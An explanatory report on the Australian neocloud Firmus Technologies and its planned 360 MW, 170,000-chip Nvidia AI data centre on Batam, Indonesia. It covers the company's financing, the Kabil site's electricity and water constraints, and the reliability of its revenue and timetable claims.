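# Firmus's 360 MW Nvidia AI data centre in Batam, Indonesia

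## Firmus and the business of renting AI chips, 2019 to April 2026

In late June 2026, the Australian company Firmus Technologies announced plans to build a 360-megawatt data centre campus on the Indonesian island of Batam and fill it with up to 170,000 Nvidia chips by 2028 (Stanciuc, *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*, 2026). Firmus will buy the hardware from Nvidia and rent out its computing power, and Nvidia will earn a share of the rent as well as the sale price, according to *Nvidia partners with Firmus Technologies to power AI-infrastructure* (The News International, 2026).

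### How a company earns money by renting out chips

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that AI models need. Most are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, very large cloud and internet companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Firmus belongs to a younger group of companies, the neoclouds, whose main business is renting out accelerators. Hyperscalers can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, but neoclouds have to find the money elsewhere.

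An AI laboratory or hyperscaler that needs more computing power signs an offtake agreement, a contract to buy capacity in advance, often for several years. Sean (2026) explains in *What Does Firmus Do?*, an analysis on the investment blog Second Order, that Firmus's contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved chips whether or not it uses them. The wider market usually prices capacity by the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator rented for one hour, so an accelerator that runs all year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours. Firmus rents out chips in whole blocks for years at a time, so the customer carries the risk that some of those hours go unused. Firmus keeps the risk of delivering late and the risk that the chips will fetch little after the contract ends.

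Once it has a customer, the neocloud orders the chips and pays part of the price before they arrive. Sean thinks Firmus's business gets stuck at this point, because it has to pay for the chips well before the customers who have signed for them start to pay. Customers can narrow the gap by paying early. WhiteFiber, another neocloud, expected to fund one of its contracts partly with 12 months of service fees paid in advance.

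Lenders can supply much of the rest, lending against customers' promises to pay. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Firmus on its largest loan, said Firmus can draw on the loan against signed long-term contracts with hyperscalers and other "blue-chip" customers. The loan is senior and secured, so the lenders rank ahead of other creditors and have a claim on assets if Firmus fails to repay. The Next Web found that institutions elsewhere in the industry also provide long-term money against contracted revenue from hyperscalers and AI laboratories. Lenders expect Meta to pay, so a contract with Meta supports a loan far better than one with a young start-up. Nvidia's part in the Batam deal addresses the difficulty of borrowing against a start-up's contract.

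The chips also need a hall with power and cooling, which a neocloud can build or lease. In Batam the hall belongs to the data centre company DayOne, according to ServerNews' *Firmus при поддержке NVIDIA развернёт в Индонезии ИИ-кластер из 170 тыс. ускорителей* (2026). A hall's size can be measured by its IT power, the megawatts (MW) of electricity its computers use, excluding cooling and electrical losses. *Southgate Melbourne* (2026), a profile by the research group Epoch AI of the largest site Firmus now runs, lists about 18,400 accelerators and 41 MW of IT power, or about 2.2 kilowatts for each accelerator and its share of the surrounding equipment.

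Firmus starts collecting rent only when the machines are running. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Melbourne site at US$1.6 billion. The site's accelerators can supply about 161 million GPU-hours a year, so Firmus would need roughly US$2 per GPU-hour to recover that outlay over five years, not counting electricity, interest and the hall. According to Sean, Nvidia, the landlords and the builders take their money early, and Firmus earns its margin last.

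### From Bitcoin mining to AI, 2019 to 2024

Oliver Curtis, Tim Rosenfield and Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019. Curtis and Rosenfield are cousins, and none of the three had a technical background, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *From Jail to the C-Suite* (2026). Rosenfield had run a lingerie company and Levee had held management jobs in the resources industry. Curtis, a former investment banker, went to prison in 2016 on a one-year sentence for insider trading. His conviction matters to the company's finances because the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), where Firmus hoped to list, requires chief executives and directors to be of "good fame and character" and can refuse to list a company that fails the test.

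Firmus set out to mine Bitcoin with less power, Intelligent Data Centres reported. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock on calculations that earn them new coins, which takes a great deal of electricity, some of it for cooling. Firmus developed a form of immersion cooling, in which servers sit in a bath of non-conductive fluid that the magazine described as about 1,000 times more effective than air at drawing off heat. Rosenfield told Intelligent CIO APAC that the founders soon saw uses for the method beyond cryptocurrency. One immersion rack could hold 100 kilowatts of equipment, which suited GPU servers because they use so much power, and Firmus built a data centre in Tasmania to offer them to the public as a cloud service called Supercloud.

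Firmus was still small in September 2022, with 25 employees across Tasmania and a research site at St Leonards, near Launceston, as Treacy reported in *Launceston's role in launching computing juggernaut* (2022). Rosenfield, who was then chief executive and lived in Melbourne, told Treacy that Firmus had chosen Tasmania as its base because hydroelectric power was cheap there.

Accounts differ on where Firmus began. Sean says it started as a Bitcoin miner in Sydney. In a release from the electricity retailer Aurora Energy (2026) about a Tasmanian power contract, Curtis called it "proudly Tasmania-founded". The state's minister for innovation, Ellis (2026), wrote to a member of parliament that Firmus had operated in Launceston since 2019. In May 2026, Curtis told a committee on energy that the company was founded in about 2019 and first came to Tasmania in early 2020 (Parliament of Tasmania,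 2026).

On that evidence, Firmus had its first plant in Tasmania but was not founded there. None of these statements from the company or the state suggests that it was founded in Sydney either. The timeline on Firmus's website, *Founded to rethink how AI infrastructure is built, deployed and run*, gives only "Incorporated in Australia" for 2019. The year of incorporation is the safer one to use, because the founders have been loose with dates as well. Rosenfield's remarks in 2022 dated the St Leonards site to about 2018, and Capital Brief's *'There's always going to be haters'* reports that Curtis told investors in August 2025 that the business was seven to eight years old.

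Firmus moved into Singapore in 2023. ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, a Singaporean operator, invested US$100 million to use the cooling technology in its own projects, The Sydney Morning Herald reported. That year Firmus also opened a cloud service there, under the name SMC, for AI customers in South-East Asia. Firmus converted an existing building at Loyang and turned a basement car park at a site called Media Hub into a 3 MW GPU hall. Sean says Firmus runs 46 MW in total today, including 42 MW in Melbourne. That leaves about 4 MW for Singapore, and the Batam campus would be about ninety times as large.

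Firmus seems to have turned from Bitcoin to AI gradually, although Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) dates the change to 2024. Rosenfield was already promoting the cooling system for AI and GPUs in 2022, and the Singapore service opened a year later. Firmus now claims it was designing systems for more than 1,000 GPUs in 2019, but its former chair, Ted Pretty, traced the original idea to the early days of cryptocurrency mining. He helped redirect the technology towards AI after Bitcoin prices fell.

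After the turn, Firmus promised investors low costs. Curtis told an investment breakfast in August 2025 that Firmus built and ran its sites for about half of what competitors spent. The Sydney Morning Herald tested the claim against power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the energy a site uses to the energy that reaches its computers. Firmus now claims a PUE of 1.1 or below for new sites, against a global average of about 1.5. It had also advertised 1.03, which its spokesperson described as a "point measurement" from the 2021 immersion hall in Tasmania.

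A figure of 1.1 is achievable, but lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 saves about 27 per cent of a site's electricity for the same computing work. Electricity is only one of the running costs, so better cooling alone cannot halve them. Greg Boorer, chief executive of CDC Data Centres, Firmus's partner in Melbourne, defended the energy claims as broadly accurate and added that much of the performance depended on what CDC had built.

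### Project Southgate and the Melbourne hall

In July 2025 Firmus and the Tasmanian government announced a campus at St Leonards called Project Southgate. About two months later the Launceston council approved it as a A$2.1 billion development with two server halls on five hectares and around 30 staff on site, according to w.media's *Firmus wins approval to build $2.1bn AI Factory in Launceston* (2025).

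In October Firmus (2025) announced an alliance with CDC and Nvidia to extend Southgate to the mainland, targeting 1.6 gigawatts (1,600 MW) by 2028 at a cost of up to A$73.3 billion. The target is about 35 times the capacity Firmus runs today. The alliance with CDC ended in 2026. The near-term commitment was up to 150 MW in Melbourne and Tasmania by mid-2026, with 54,000 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. Firmus had already ordered 18,500 of them for Melbourne and expected to switch them on by April 2026.

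Reports disagree on what the first A$4.5 billion was to pay for. Firmus assigned the whole sum to Melbourne, but Energy Connects' *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive* (2025) reports that it covered both Melbourne and Tasmania. Epoch AI later estimated Melbourne's cost at US$1.6 billion, about A$2.5 billion at the October 2025 exchange rate, which makes it more likely that the money was for both.

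CDC built and owns the Melbourne hall, though Firmus gave the impression of being the builder when it wrote in February 2026 that its "AI Factories" were under construction at several Australian sites. Firmus's own announcement of October 2025 has a section headed "Built by CDC", and CDC describes itself as the project's data centre provider. The clearest document comes from Infratil, an owner of CDC that has a duty to inform its shareholders. *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* describes the first stage as about 40 MW of CDC capacity at a CDC site. Boorer told The Sydney Morning Herald that CDC builds the shell and the power systems, and Firmus installs its cooling inside. Firmus also owns the chips, as Epoch AI notes. Firmus is therefore a tenant with its own machines in Melbourne, and it will be in much the same position in Batam.

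On 9 February 2026 Chanticleer (2026), a column in The Australian Financial Review, reported that Firmus was close to signing Meta as a customer and that A$2 billion of Nvidia chips would arrive within six weeks. Three weeks later Firmus (2026) announced a multi-year contract, worth several billion dollars, for about 18,400 GB300s in Melbourne, describing the customer only as a leading global technology company. Sean identifies the user of the Melbourne hall as Meta, which fits the February report.

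Firmus therefore ordered the chips at least four and a half months before it announced the contract that would pay for nearly all of them. In October it said the chips were for Australian businesses, universities, government and start-ups, and named Nvidia's cloud service, DGX Cloud, as an early user. By March almost all of them were going to one foreign company. Firmus called the contract its second large one for Southgate and did not name the first customer.

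This sequence was riskier than the standard one because, if the negotiations had failed, Firmus would have held a very large shipment of chips without the contract its lenders wanted to see. The approach worked, but not on schedule. Epoch AI judged from satellite images taken on 11 May 2026 that construction was not quite complete, and it estimates that the hall began operating in August, four months after the original date.

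The Tasmanian campus was to be about twice as large. Firmus planned to install about 36,800 GB300s there by late 2026. In March, it signed a three-year agreement with Aurora Energy for up to 104 MW of power. Firmus is building this campus on open land, unlike the Melbourne hall.

### Shareholders and lenders

Firmus paid for this growth with a rapid series of share sales and one very large loan. It held its first pre-listing round in June 2025, according to w.media's *AI infrastructure builder Firmus raises $280m in preparation for 2026 ASX listing* (2025). Nvidia invested in September, according to Startup Daily's *Roxy Jacenko's husband now has a unicorn data centre startup*, and again in November, when Firmus's valuation was about three times its September level. SiliconANGLE's *AI infrastructure startup Firmus raises $327M to build data centers in Australia* (2025) gives the figures for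 both rounds in US dollars, and Startup Daily's *AI data centre startup Firmus valuation trebles to $6 billion* (2025) gives the November figures in Australian dollars. Capital Brief's *Firmus lands $14b debt facility led by Blackstone, Coatue* also reports an investment by Maas Group, an Australian company that makes parts for Firmus's data centres.

| Date | Amount | Investors or lenders named | Valuation | Source |
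|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A$280 million in shares (about US$180 million) | None | Not given | w.media |
| September 2025 | A$330 million in shares (US$215 million) | Nvidia, Ellerston Capital | A$1.85 billion | Startup Daily, Information Age |
| November 2025 | A$500 million in shares (US$327 million) | Nvidia, Ellerston Capital | A$6 billion (US$3.9 billion) | SiliconANGLE, Startup Daily |
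| Early February 2026 | A$100 million in shares (about US$70 million) | Maas Group | Not given | Capital Brief |
| 9 February 2026 | US$10 billion debt facility (A$14.2 billion) | Blackstone, Coatue | Does not apply | Capital Brief |
| April 2026 | US$505 million in shares | Coatue, Nvidia | US$5.5 billion | Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Data Center Builder Firmus Raises $505 Million* (2026) |

The debt facility is by far the largest entry. Firmus (2026) announced that it had secured US$10 billion from funds led by the investment manager Blackstone, with support from the technology investor Coatue. The figure is a limit on what Firmus may borrow. Milbank describes the borrowing as tied to signed customer contracts, and Firmus announced the Melbourne contract three weeks after the facility. Borrowing the full cost of the Melbourne site, as estimated by Epoch AI, would use only about 16 per cent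 of the limit. The rest depends on customers Firmus has yet to sign or sites still to be finished.

Coatue then led the share sale of April 2026. Firmus (2026) wrote that it "expects to secure" the US$505 million, subject to closing conditions, at a post-money valuation of US$5.5 billion, which includes the new cash. Investors therefore valued the existing business at about US$5 billion, up from US$3.9 billion in November.

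Firmus also said the round would bring the equity it had raised over the previous six months to US$1.35 billion. The rounds announced from November to April total about US$900 million, and the total reaches US$1.3 billion only if rounds since June 2025 are included. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $505M at $5.5B valuation ahead of ASX IPO* (2026) gives about US$715 million for all of 2025, close to the sum of that year's three rounds in the table. Either Firmus counted a period longer than six months or it had raised money that it did not announce.

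Nvidia's presence in these rounds helped Firmus with other investors. Boorer argued that companies such as Nvidia and Blackstone do not back a business without substance. The Sydney Morning Herald was justifiably more cautious. Nvidia has bought stakes in dozens of AI infrastructure companies, each a likely buyer of its chips. By April 2026 Nvidia was Firmus's supplier and shareholder, and had agreed to become a customer through DGX Cloud. Its investment is good evidence that it wanted Firmus to grow, but weaker evidence that Firmus can build for half the usual cost.

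Firmus was by then preparing to list on the ASX in June or July and raise about another US$2 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Its pitch to fund managers included a revenue pipeline of US$9.1 billion, most of it from two customers, according to The Australian Financial Review's *Firmus Talks Up Data Centre Sale-and-Leasebacks in IPO Pitch* (2026). Firmus also told them that it wanted to sell the land under its data centres as it finished them and lease the sites back. The sales would free up cash for more chips, but Firmus would owe rent for years afterwards, regardless of how much its own customers were paying.

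## Why Batam: the island, its electricity and DayOne's campus

Batam is an Indonesian island just south of Singapore, about 45 minutes away by ferry. Companies are building data centres there largely because Singapore is short of land and electricity. According to *A Digital Boom in a Thirsty City*, Pratama's investigation for the Indonesian news site Katadata, Singapore halted new data centres in 2019 and lifted the halt in 2022, but only for projects that meet strict efficiency and sustainability rules. Projects in Singapore can be small by AI standards. DayOne, the Singapore-based company that will house Firmus's chips, has a 20 MW building as its first data centre there. The 360 MW campus on Batam would be eighteen times as large.

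Much of the overflow went first to Johor, the Malaysian state on Singapore's northern border. Its data centre capacity has grown from 10 MW to 2,100 MW in about five years, according to a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Can’t cook or shower* (2026). But building there is becoming harder. Malaysia's government said in July 2026 that it would approve data centres only where it was sure of enough power and water, and Johor residents have protested over dust and flash floods from construction sites.

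Batam also has undersea cables to Singapore. Because the island is a free trade zone, companies can generally import equipment without customs duty or value-added tax, a large saving for a company importing billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nongsa Digital Park, in the island's north-east, is also a special economic zone with its own tax incentives for digital businesses. By July 2025 the park was full, Indonesia's chief economic minister said in w.media's *Batam zone ‘full’; govt plans expansion* (2025), and Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle were among the companies that had secured places.

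Batam is still the smaller of Indonesia's two main data centre locations. KPMG (2026) estimates that it has about 30 per cent of the combined capacity of Greater Jakarta, Batam and East Java, while Greater Jakarta has about 68 per cent. According to TechNode Global, the research firm BMI expects Jakarta to remain the centre of the domestic market and estimates Batam's pipeline at a little over 400 MW. If that estimate includes Firmus's 360 MW project, the project makes up most of the pipeline.

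Being close to Singapore probably matters less to Firmus than to its neighbours. Firmus is looking for customers among AI companies anywhere in the world, and a developer can train a model far from the people who will use it. Firmus most needs a very large block of power within a year or two, which DayOne could offer.

### DayOne and the Oracle cluster at Nongsa

DayOne was the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data centre operator, before it separated and was renamed. Its first project on Batam began under the GDS name, as a venture with the Indonesia Investment Authority (INA), the country's sovereign wealth fund. In June 2025 two Singaporean banks, DBS and UOB, lent the project IDR 6.7 trillion (about US$410 million) to build and run three data centres at Nongsa Digital Park with 72 MW of IT power. UOB (2025) called the loan the largest ever made in rupiah for data centres, and said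 the venture was INA's first data centre investment.

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, now fills those buildings with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the site cost US$2.7 billion and has the computing power of about 84,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip Epoch AI uses as a common unit. The chips are probably newer B200s and B300s. DayOne has said only that its customer is a "leading global tech company", but Epoch AI identified the customer as Oracle from Oracle's announcement of a Batam cloud region and later reports that it was leasing DayOne's buildings in Indonesia.

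The loan equals about 15 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the whole site's cost. The chips probably cost far more than the buildings, even after counting the money DayOne and INA put in themselves. At its own campus, Firmus will be in Oracle's position, but without Oracle's other businesses to help pay for the chips.

DayOne finished its three buildings at Nongsa a few months late. UOB had expected them all by the end of 2025. Epoch AI judges from satellite images and company statements that two were running by May 2025 and the third by April 2026, nearly four years after DayOne began clearing the land. The third building took only about ten months to go from a half-built shell to operation. DayOne has also built at the size Firmus wants. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts its Johor campus at 473 MW of IT power.

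The Oracle site is good evidence that a company can install and run tens of thousands of advanced AI chips on Batam, but weaker evidence that the island can keep a large cluster at full power. In November 2026, Kwin Fo, president director of the state-owned electricity company PLN Batam, said the company was delivering less than 50 MW to all of Batam's data centres together (Tahang, 2026, *PLN Batam Ungkap Pasokan Listrik Data Center Masih Minim*, in the newspaper Batam Pos).

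Oracle's computers would use 72 MW at full load, excluding cooling. Both figures can be right if Epoch AI's describes what the buildings can support and Oracle is using only part of that capacity. If Fo's number is right, nobody has yet run an AI cluster of even 50 MW from Batam's public grid.

### Firmus's site is almost certainly Kabil

DayOne's second campus is at Kabil, an industrial estate outside the Nongsa economic zone. BTW Media states that Firmus's 360 MW data centre will be built there. The companies' own descriptions are less exact, with NVIDIA giving the location as "Batam, Indonesia". The announcement reproduced in TelecomTV's *Firmus to build 170,000 GPU AI factory campus with NVIDIA* says Firmus is developing the campus with DayOne.

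Kabil is the only plausible site because of its electricity supply. DayOne's Nongsa campus has 72 MW, and Oracle occupies it. At Kabil, DayOne has a contract for about 450 MW, enough for Firmus with some left for cooling or other tenants. DayOne has described no other site on the island that could take a project of this size. The dates also fit. DayOne signed the contract in April 2026, ten weeks before Firmus announced its campus, and the power is due in phases during 2026 and 2027. Firmus wants to start in the first quarter of 2027, according to *BP Batam Sambut Investasi AI Firmus Technologies* (Putut, 2026).

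Kabil has drawn other data centres. NeutraDC-Nxera, a venture led by Telkom Indonesia, is building 56 MW of capacity there for US$600 million, and its chief executive told Pratama that the infrastructure was more ready than at Nongsa. But tenants at Kabil do not get the Nongsa zone's tax incentives.

### A 450 MW contract on a 930 MW grid

PLN Batam and DayOne signed the supply agreement on 17 April 2026 at the offices of BP Batam, the government agency that runs the free trade zone. BP Batam (2026) and DayOne both give the agreement's size as 511 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or about 450 MW.

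The two units measure different things. On an alternating-current grid, the voltage and the current can fall out of step, and then only part of the current does useful work. Cables and transformers still have to carry all of it, so engineers size them in MVA. Megawatts measure the useful part:

real power (MW) = apparent power (MVA) × power factor

The power factor is about 0.88 (450 divided by 511). The megawatt figure is the one to compare with power stations and the 360 MW campus.

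In July a PLN Batam official gave DayOne's requirement as "2 x 511" MVA (Alfian, 2026, *PLN Batam Siapkan Tambahan Listrik 2.070 MW*). Added together, the two figures would be about 900 MW, more than the whole island was then using. More likely, DayOne will have two connections, each able to carry the full load if the other fails, which is common practice for large data centres. The official described another customer's request in the same form, as 2 x 305 MVA.

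Even at 450 MW, the contract is very large for Batam. It equals 58 per cent of the October 2026 load on the grid, which also serves the neighbouring island of Bintan, and three times the grid's spare capacity. The table compares PLN Batam's figures with a scenario in which DayOne draws all the power it has reserved.

| Date | Supply | Load | Spare capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 880.5 MW | 756.5 MW (peak, in May) | 124 MW | Alfian |
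| October 2026 | About 930 MW | About 780 MW | About 150 MW | Widodo |
| End of 2027, with DayOne at 450 MW and no other growth | 1,200 to 1,300 MW (PLN Batam's target) | About 1,230 MW | From a 30 MW shortfall to 70 MW spare | Calculated from Widodo and BP Batam |

*PLN Batam Bantah Blackout Dipicu Tes Data Center* (Widodo, 2026) gives the October figures and the target. The last row is optimistic for PLN Batam because it assumes no growth in other demand. Fo told the newspaper that electricity demand on Batam was growing by more than 15 per cent a year, against 3 to 4 per cent for Indonesia as a whole. Another year of growth at that rate would raise the load to about 900 MW without DayOne's contract and about 1,350 MW with it.

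PLN Batam does not expect this. It forecasts that load will rise by 300 to 400 MW in total from 2027 to 2032, less than DayOne's contract alone. Fo also said the data centres now under development would run at no more than 10 per cent of their capacity when they open. For DayOne at Kabil that would mean about 45 MW, which the present reserve could cover.

Firmus's plan is hard to fit with that forecast. It intends to fill the campus during 2027 and 2028, and customers on take-or-pay contracts have a strong reason to keep the chips busy. On that schedule, the campus would take about two years to use most of the growth PLN Batam expects over six. Either Firmus will take longer than it says or PLN Batam's forecast is too low.

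Other data centres have reserved power. EGS, the 305 MVA customer, had reached the contract stage by July. NeutraDC-Nxera has an agreement for up to 90 MVA between 2025 and 2028, according to w.media's *PLN Batam inks electricity deal with NeutraDC Nxera* (2025). Together with DayOne's, these requests come to about 800 MW at the same power factor, slightly more than everyone on the grid uses today. Data centres rarely draw all the power they reserve, but PLN Batam needs a lot of new generation even if they draw half.

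Alfian reports that PLN Batam is preparing 2,070 MW of additional supply in the coming years, more than twice what it has now. The firmest part is a July 2026 contract to buy the output of two 150 MW gas-fired plants, Batam 3 and Batam 4 (RRI, *Batam Secures 300 MW Power Boost to Support Industrial Growth*, 2026). Both are combined-cycle plants, which also use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. Such plants usually take two years or more to build, so these two may well not be ready by the end of 2027. PLN Batam is also planning solar farms and batteries.

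Pratama, writing before 2026, found little concern about electricity because the grid had a 37 per cent reserve margin. By October 2026 Widodo put the margin at 16 per cent of supply. That was shortly after a blackout hit Batam and Bintan on 12 October, which Batam Pos later said lasted 18 hours. Rumours spread that a data centre had caused it by testing its equipment at high power. Fo denied any connection and said no such test had taken place. His figure of under 50 MW for the whole sector partly supports him, because the spare capacity was three times as large, but it does not rule out a fault set off by a sudden change in load.

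PLN Batam prepared to compensate its customers for the blackout, at a rate of 10 per cent for businesses, according to *PLN Batam Siapkan Kompensasi Dampak Blackout, Pelanggan Bisnis Dapat 10 Persen* (Ahmadi, 2026). A discount on the electricity bill would do little to make up for the income that a company renting out chips by the hour loses in a blackout. Firmus will need backup generators like those Epoch AI saw at the Oracle site, and enough fuel to run them for a day.

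The deal's effect on other customers' bills depends mainly on the price and any minimum payment, which neither DayOne nor BP Batam disclosed when they announced it. If DayOne must pay for most of the 450 MW whether or not it uses it, PLN Batam can rely on that income to build power stations. If DayOne pays only for what it uses and Firmus's campus fills slowly, PLN Batam could be left with idle plants, and households or the state might have to cover the cost. If the campus fills before the new plants are ready, the grid will have less spare capacity for everyone.

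Fossil fuels generate most of Batam's electricity. Running constantly at 360 MW, Firmus's campus would use about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so powering the campus entirely from new gas plants would emit around 1.3 million tonnes a year, and older plants would emit more. BP Batam and PLN Batam have signed a memorandum to develop over 200 MW of solar power, but that figure is the output in full sun. Averaged over day and night, 200 MW of panels would produce perhaps 30 MW, about a twelfth of what the campus would use.

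### Water and the protests at Nongsa

Water is the more contentious subject on the island. Batam has no large river and little groundwater, so it depends on six rain-fed reservoirs. They supply about 382 million litres a day, which Pratama describes as just enough. BP Batam counts 18 areas where supply is poor, and the taps in some higher neighbourhoods run for two hours a day. BP Batam estimates repairs would cost Rp 1.4 trillion (about US$85 million), nearly three-quarters of its annual budget. The national government turned down its request for the money.

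Data centres use water mainly for cooling. The Oracle site's cooling towers remove heat by evaporating some of their water. According to BP Batam's figures, nine data centres planned at Nongsa, with a combined 285 MW of IT power, will need 29 million litres of water a day by 2032. Adding the NeutraDC-Nxera site at Kabil brings the total to 8.4 per cent of the island's present water supply.

Those figures predate Firmus's announcement. A 360 MW campus would need about 37 million litres of water a day at the rate BP Batam expects for Nongsa, or about 19 million at the lower rate of the NeutraDC-Nxera site. The Kabil estate supplies about 7.4 million litres a day to all 45 of its companies. Firmus plans to use liquid cooling, which can need much less water if the outdoor equipment does not rely on evaporation. Even so, Kabil's existing pipes would be enough only if the campus used well under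 half of the lower estimate.

Residents were protesting about water long before Firmus arrived. In December 2024, dozens of people from Teluk Mata Ikan, a fishing village across from Nongsa Digital Park, gathered in front of the park's data centres after about three months with very little water. They were angry that the industrial area still had a steady supply. Officials blamed a technical fault in the pipes, and the water came back within days. Global Voices' *AI-ready data centers are booming in Indonesia but water woes loom* (2026) quotes the environmentalist Gari Dafit Semet, who does not oppose development but wants the local government to balance it against the environment. Hotmauli Sidabalok, a researcher at the water foundation Amerta Air Indonesia, warned of "environmental injustice" if data centres compete with people for water.

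The protests grew during the drought of 2026. On 5 October dozens of residents blocked access to Nongsa Digital Park, according to The Straits Times' *Batam residents protest against data centre expansion as water shortages worsen* (2026). Some said they had been without piped water for months. BP Batam blamed the dry season and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to Indonesia, and promised tanker trucks and a restored supply within two days. Amsakar Achmad, who as mayor of Batam and head of BP Batam is responsible for both the residents' water supply and attracting investors such as data centre operators, said data centres had not caused the disruption.

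The evidence mostly supports the authorities' account of what caused this shortage. The water company said the nearby Nongsa Reservoir had run very low and that an electrical fault had made the shortage worse. An industry source told the news agency AFP that the digital park takes its water from a different reservoir, Duriangkang. The sector is also still small. At BP Batam's planning rate, data centres drawing less than 50 MW would need at most about 5 million litres a day, or 1.3 per cent of the island's supply.

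The residents have a stronger case about the future. Duriangkang provides about 80 per cent of Batam's water, so data centres that draw on it compete with most of the island for water. Ariastuty Sirait, a deputy chair of BP Batam, told Pratama that the authorities would eventually have to limit data centre development because data centres used too much water.

DayOne is one of the companies with data centres at the park. Another owner, the Hong Kong investment firm Gaw Capital Partners, gave the public reply to AFP, acknowledging residents' distress and pointing to closed-loop systems that reuse cooling water.

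In late September 2026 the authorities told developers to build plants that desalinate seawater for cooling. Industrial water on Batam costs about US$0.72 per cubic metre, and desalinated water costs US$1.69 to US$2.17. A campus using 37 million litres a day would therefore pay US$13 million to US$20 million more a year. Firmus expects customers to commit US$25 billion to US$30 billion over six years, so the extra cost would be well under 1 per cent of its revenue. The timing could be harder to manage, because Firmus wants its first chips running by March 2027, six months after the order.

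## The June 2026 announcement

Firmus announced its Batam plans on Monday 29 June 2026, Sydney time. The statement on its website describes a partnership with Nvidia running through 2034 and a dedicated 360 MW campus on Batam. The agreement covers up to 170,000 Nvidia accelerators through 2027 and 2028. Firmus expects US$25 billion to US$30 billion from "committed offtake agreements" in the first six years. Bushell-Embling (2026), in *Firmus partners with NVIDIA on Indonesian AI 'factory'*, converts the lower figure to A$36.3 billion. At the same rate, the upper figure is about A$43.6 billion.

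Firmus did not name a customer, opening date, exact site or cost. The campus would cost about US$13.5 billion, including chips, if its cost per megawatt matched Epoch AI's estimate for Oracle's site on Batam. That is more than the US$10 billion debt facility that Firmus arranged in February.

### Who does what

DayOne provides the site and its electricity. Firmus buys and installs the chips, then rents the computing power to customers as a cloud service. Nvidia supplies the chips and helps Firmus borrow the money to buy them.

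Firmus wrote only that it was developing the campus "in partnership with" DayOne. Data Center Map's *DayOne Kabil Tech Park*, an industry directory entry, describes the deal as a lease and lists Firmus's cloud service, SMC, as the tenant. The companies did not disclose the rent or the length of the lease in June. They also share an investor. According to w.media's *Firmus & DayOne to co-develop 360MW Nvidia AI factory in Batam* (2026), DayOne's backers are the Japanese company SoftBank and Coatue, which also led Firmus's share sale in April.

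Nvidia earns its usual price for the chips and then a share of the rent on the capacity it supports. Firmus still has to buy the hardware and find the money for it, so Stanciuc's description of this kind of deal as revenue sharing in place of upfront purchase is misleading in Firmus's case. Nvidia's credit support, which analysts describe as a promise to rent capacity that other customers do not take, makes lenders more willing to finance the purchase. Under the announced terms, Nvidia contributes chips, a reference design and credit support but does not build anything, although BTW Media lists it among the companies that agreed to develop the campus.

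NVIDIA presented the terms as a new business model for AI clouds and named one other early partner, Sharon AI, which is installing up to 40,000 GB300s. The Batam agreement covers more than four times as many chips.

### The US$25 billion to US$30 billion

Firmus said it "expects to receive" at least US$25 billion from offtake agreements, "based on customer commitments". This is less definite than saying that customers had already signed contracts for that amount. Firmus did not say how many contracts it had signed or how much of the campus they covered.

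Other evidence suggests that Firmus had not yet signed for the full amount. Stanciuc quotes Tim Rosenfield, now co-chief executive, telling Bloomberg that Firmus was building on customer demand and "contracts that we're closing", which sounds as if negotiations were still under way. NVIDIA invited companies looking for capacity to contact Firmus or Sharon AI, so some of it was probably still for sale. Firmus also gave no number of chips under contract for Batam, although it had given one when it announced its Melbourne contract in March, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026).

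Most likely, some customers had made commitments of varying firmness, and Firmus estimated what the campus would earn from them and similar customers. BTW Media rightly called the figures company estimates.

The number of chips is also uncertain, because "up to" 170,000 is a maximum and Firmus did not give a minimum. The revenue estimate seems to be based on a nearly full campus, since it works out at about US$3 per GPU-hour even if all 170,000 accelerators run for the whole six years.

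Much of the press reported the top of the range. The Next Web put US$30 billion in its headline, and Murdoch wrote for Reuters that Firmus expected to earn "up to" that amount. The range spans US$5 billion, nearly four times the US$1.35 billion that Firmus said in April it had raised over the previous six months.

Reports also differ on which six years the estimate covers. BTW Media counts them from the start of operations, but Firmus counted them from the start of the partnership. If the partnership began in June 2026, the six years end in mid-2032. A campus that opened in early 2027 would then have a little over five years to earn the money, and chips installed at the end of 2028 would have about three and a half. If the count starts in January 2027, the six years end in December 2032. A January 2027 start would fit the press's description of an eight-year partnership, because January 2027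 to December 2034 is eight years.

Firmus gave no estimate for the last two years of the partnership. By then its earliest Batam chips would be about six years old and some of the original contracts would probably have ended, leaving Firmus to rent out old hardware at whatever price it could get.

Even the lower figure averages about US$4.2 billion a year, and the six-year total is nearly three times the US$9.1 billion revenue pipeline that Firmus had presented to fund managers for its planned listing. Firmus was still preparing to list when it made the announcement, so it had a strong reason to show investors a large number. W.media reported that the listing would value the company at up to US$12 billion.

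### The timetable

Firmus's statement gives only 2027 and 2028 as dates for the chips. Press reports give a more precise start date, the first quarter of 2027. Quartz attributes it to the company, and Rosenfield gave interviews to Bloomberg and Reuters, so Firmus probably gave reporters the date without putting it in writing. *Firmus Gandeng Nvidia, Bangun AI Factory di Batam* (Ahmadi, 2026), an article in the newspaper Batam Pos, gives the same target, provided the project goes to plan.

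If the campus opens in that quarter, only part of it will open. NVIDIA expects the site to "scale to" 360 MW, and DayOne's grid power will also arrive in phases.

The end date for deliveries is less clear. Murdoch reported that they would run from the first quarter of 2027 to the start of 2028, while Firmus's own wording allows them to continue until the end of 2028. On Murdoch's dates, Firmus would have to install about 14,000 accelerators a month, or roughly the whole Melbourne order every six weeks. Over two full years, the rate would be about 7,000 a month.

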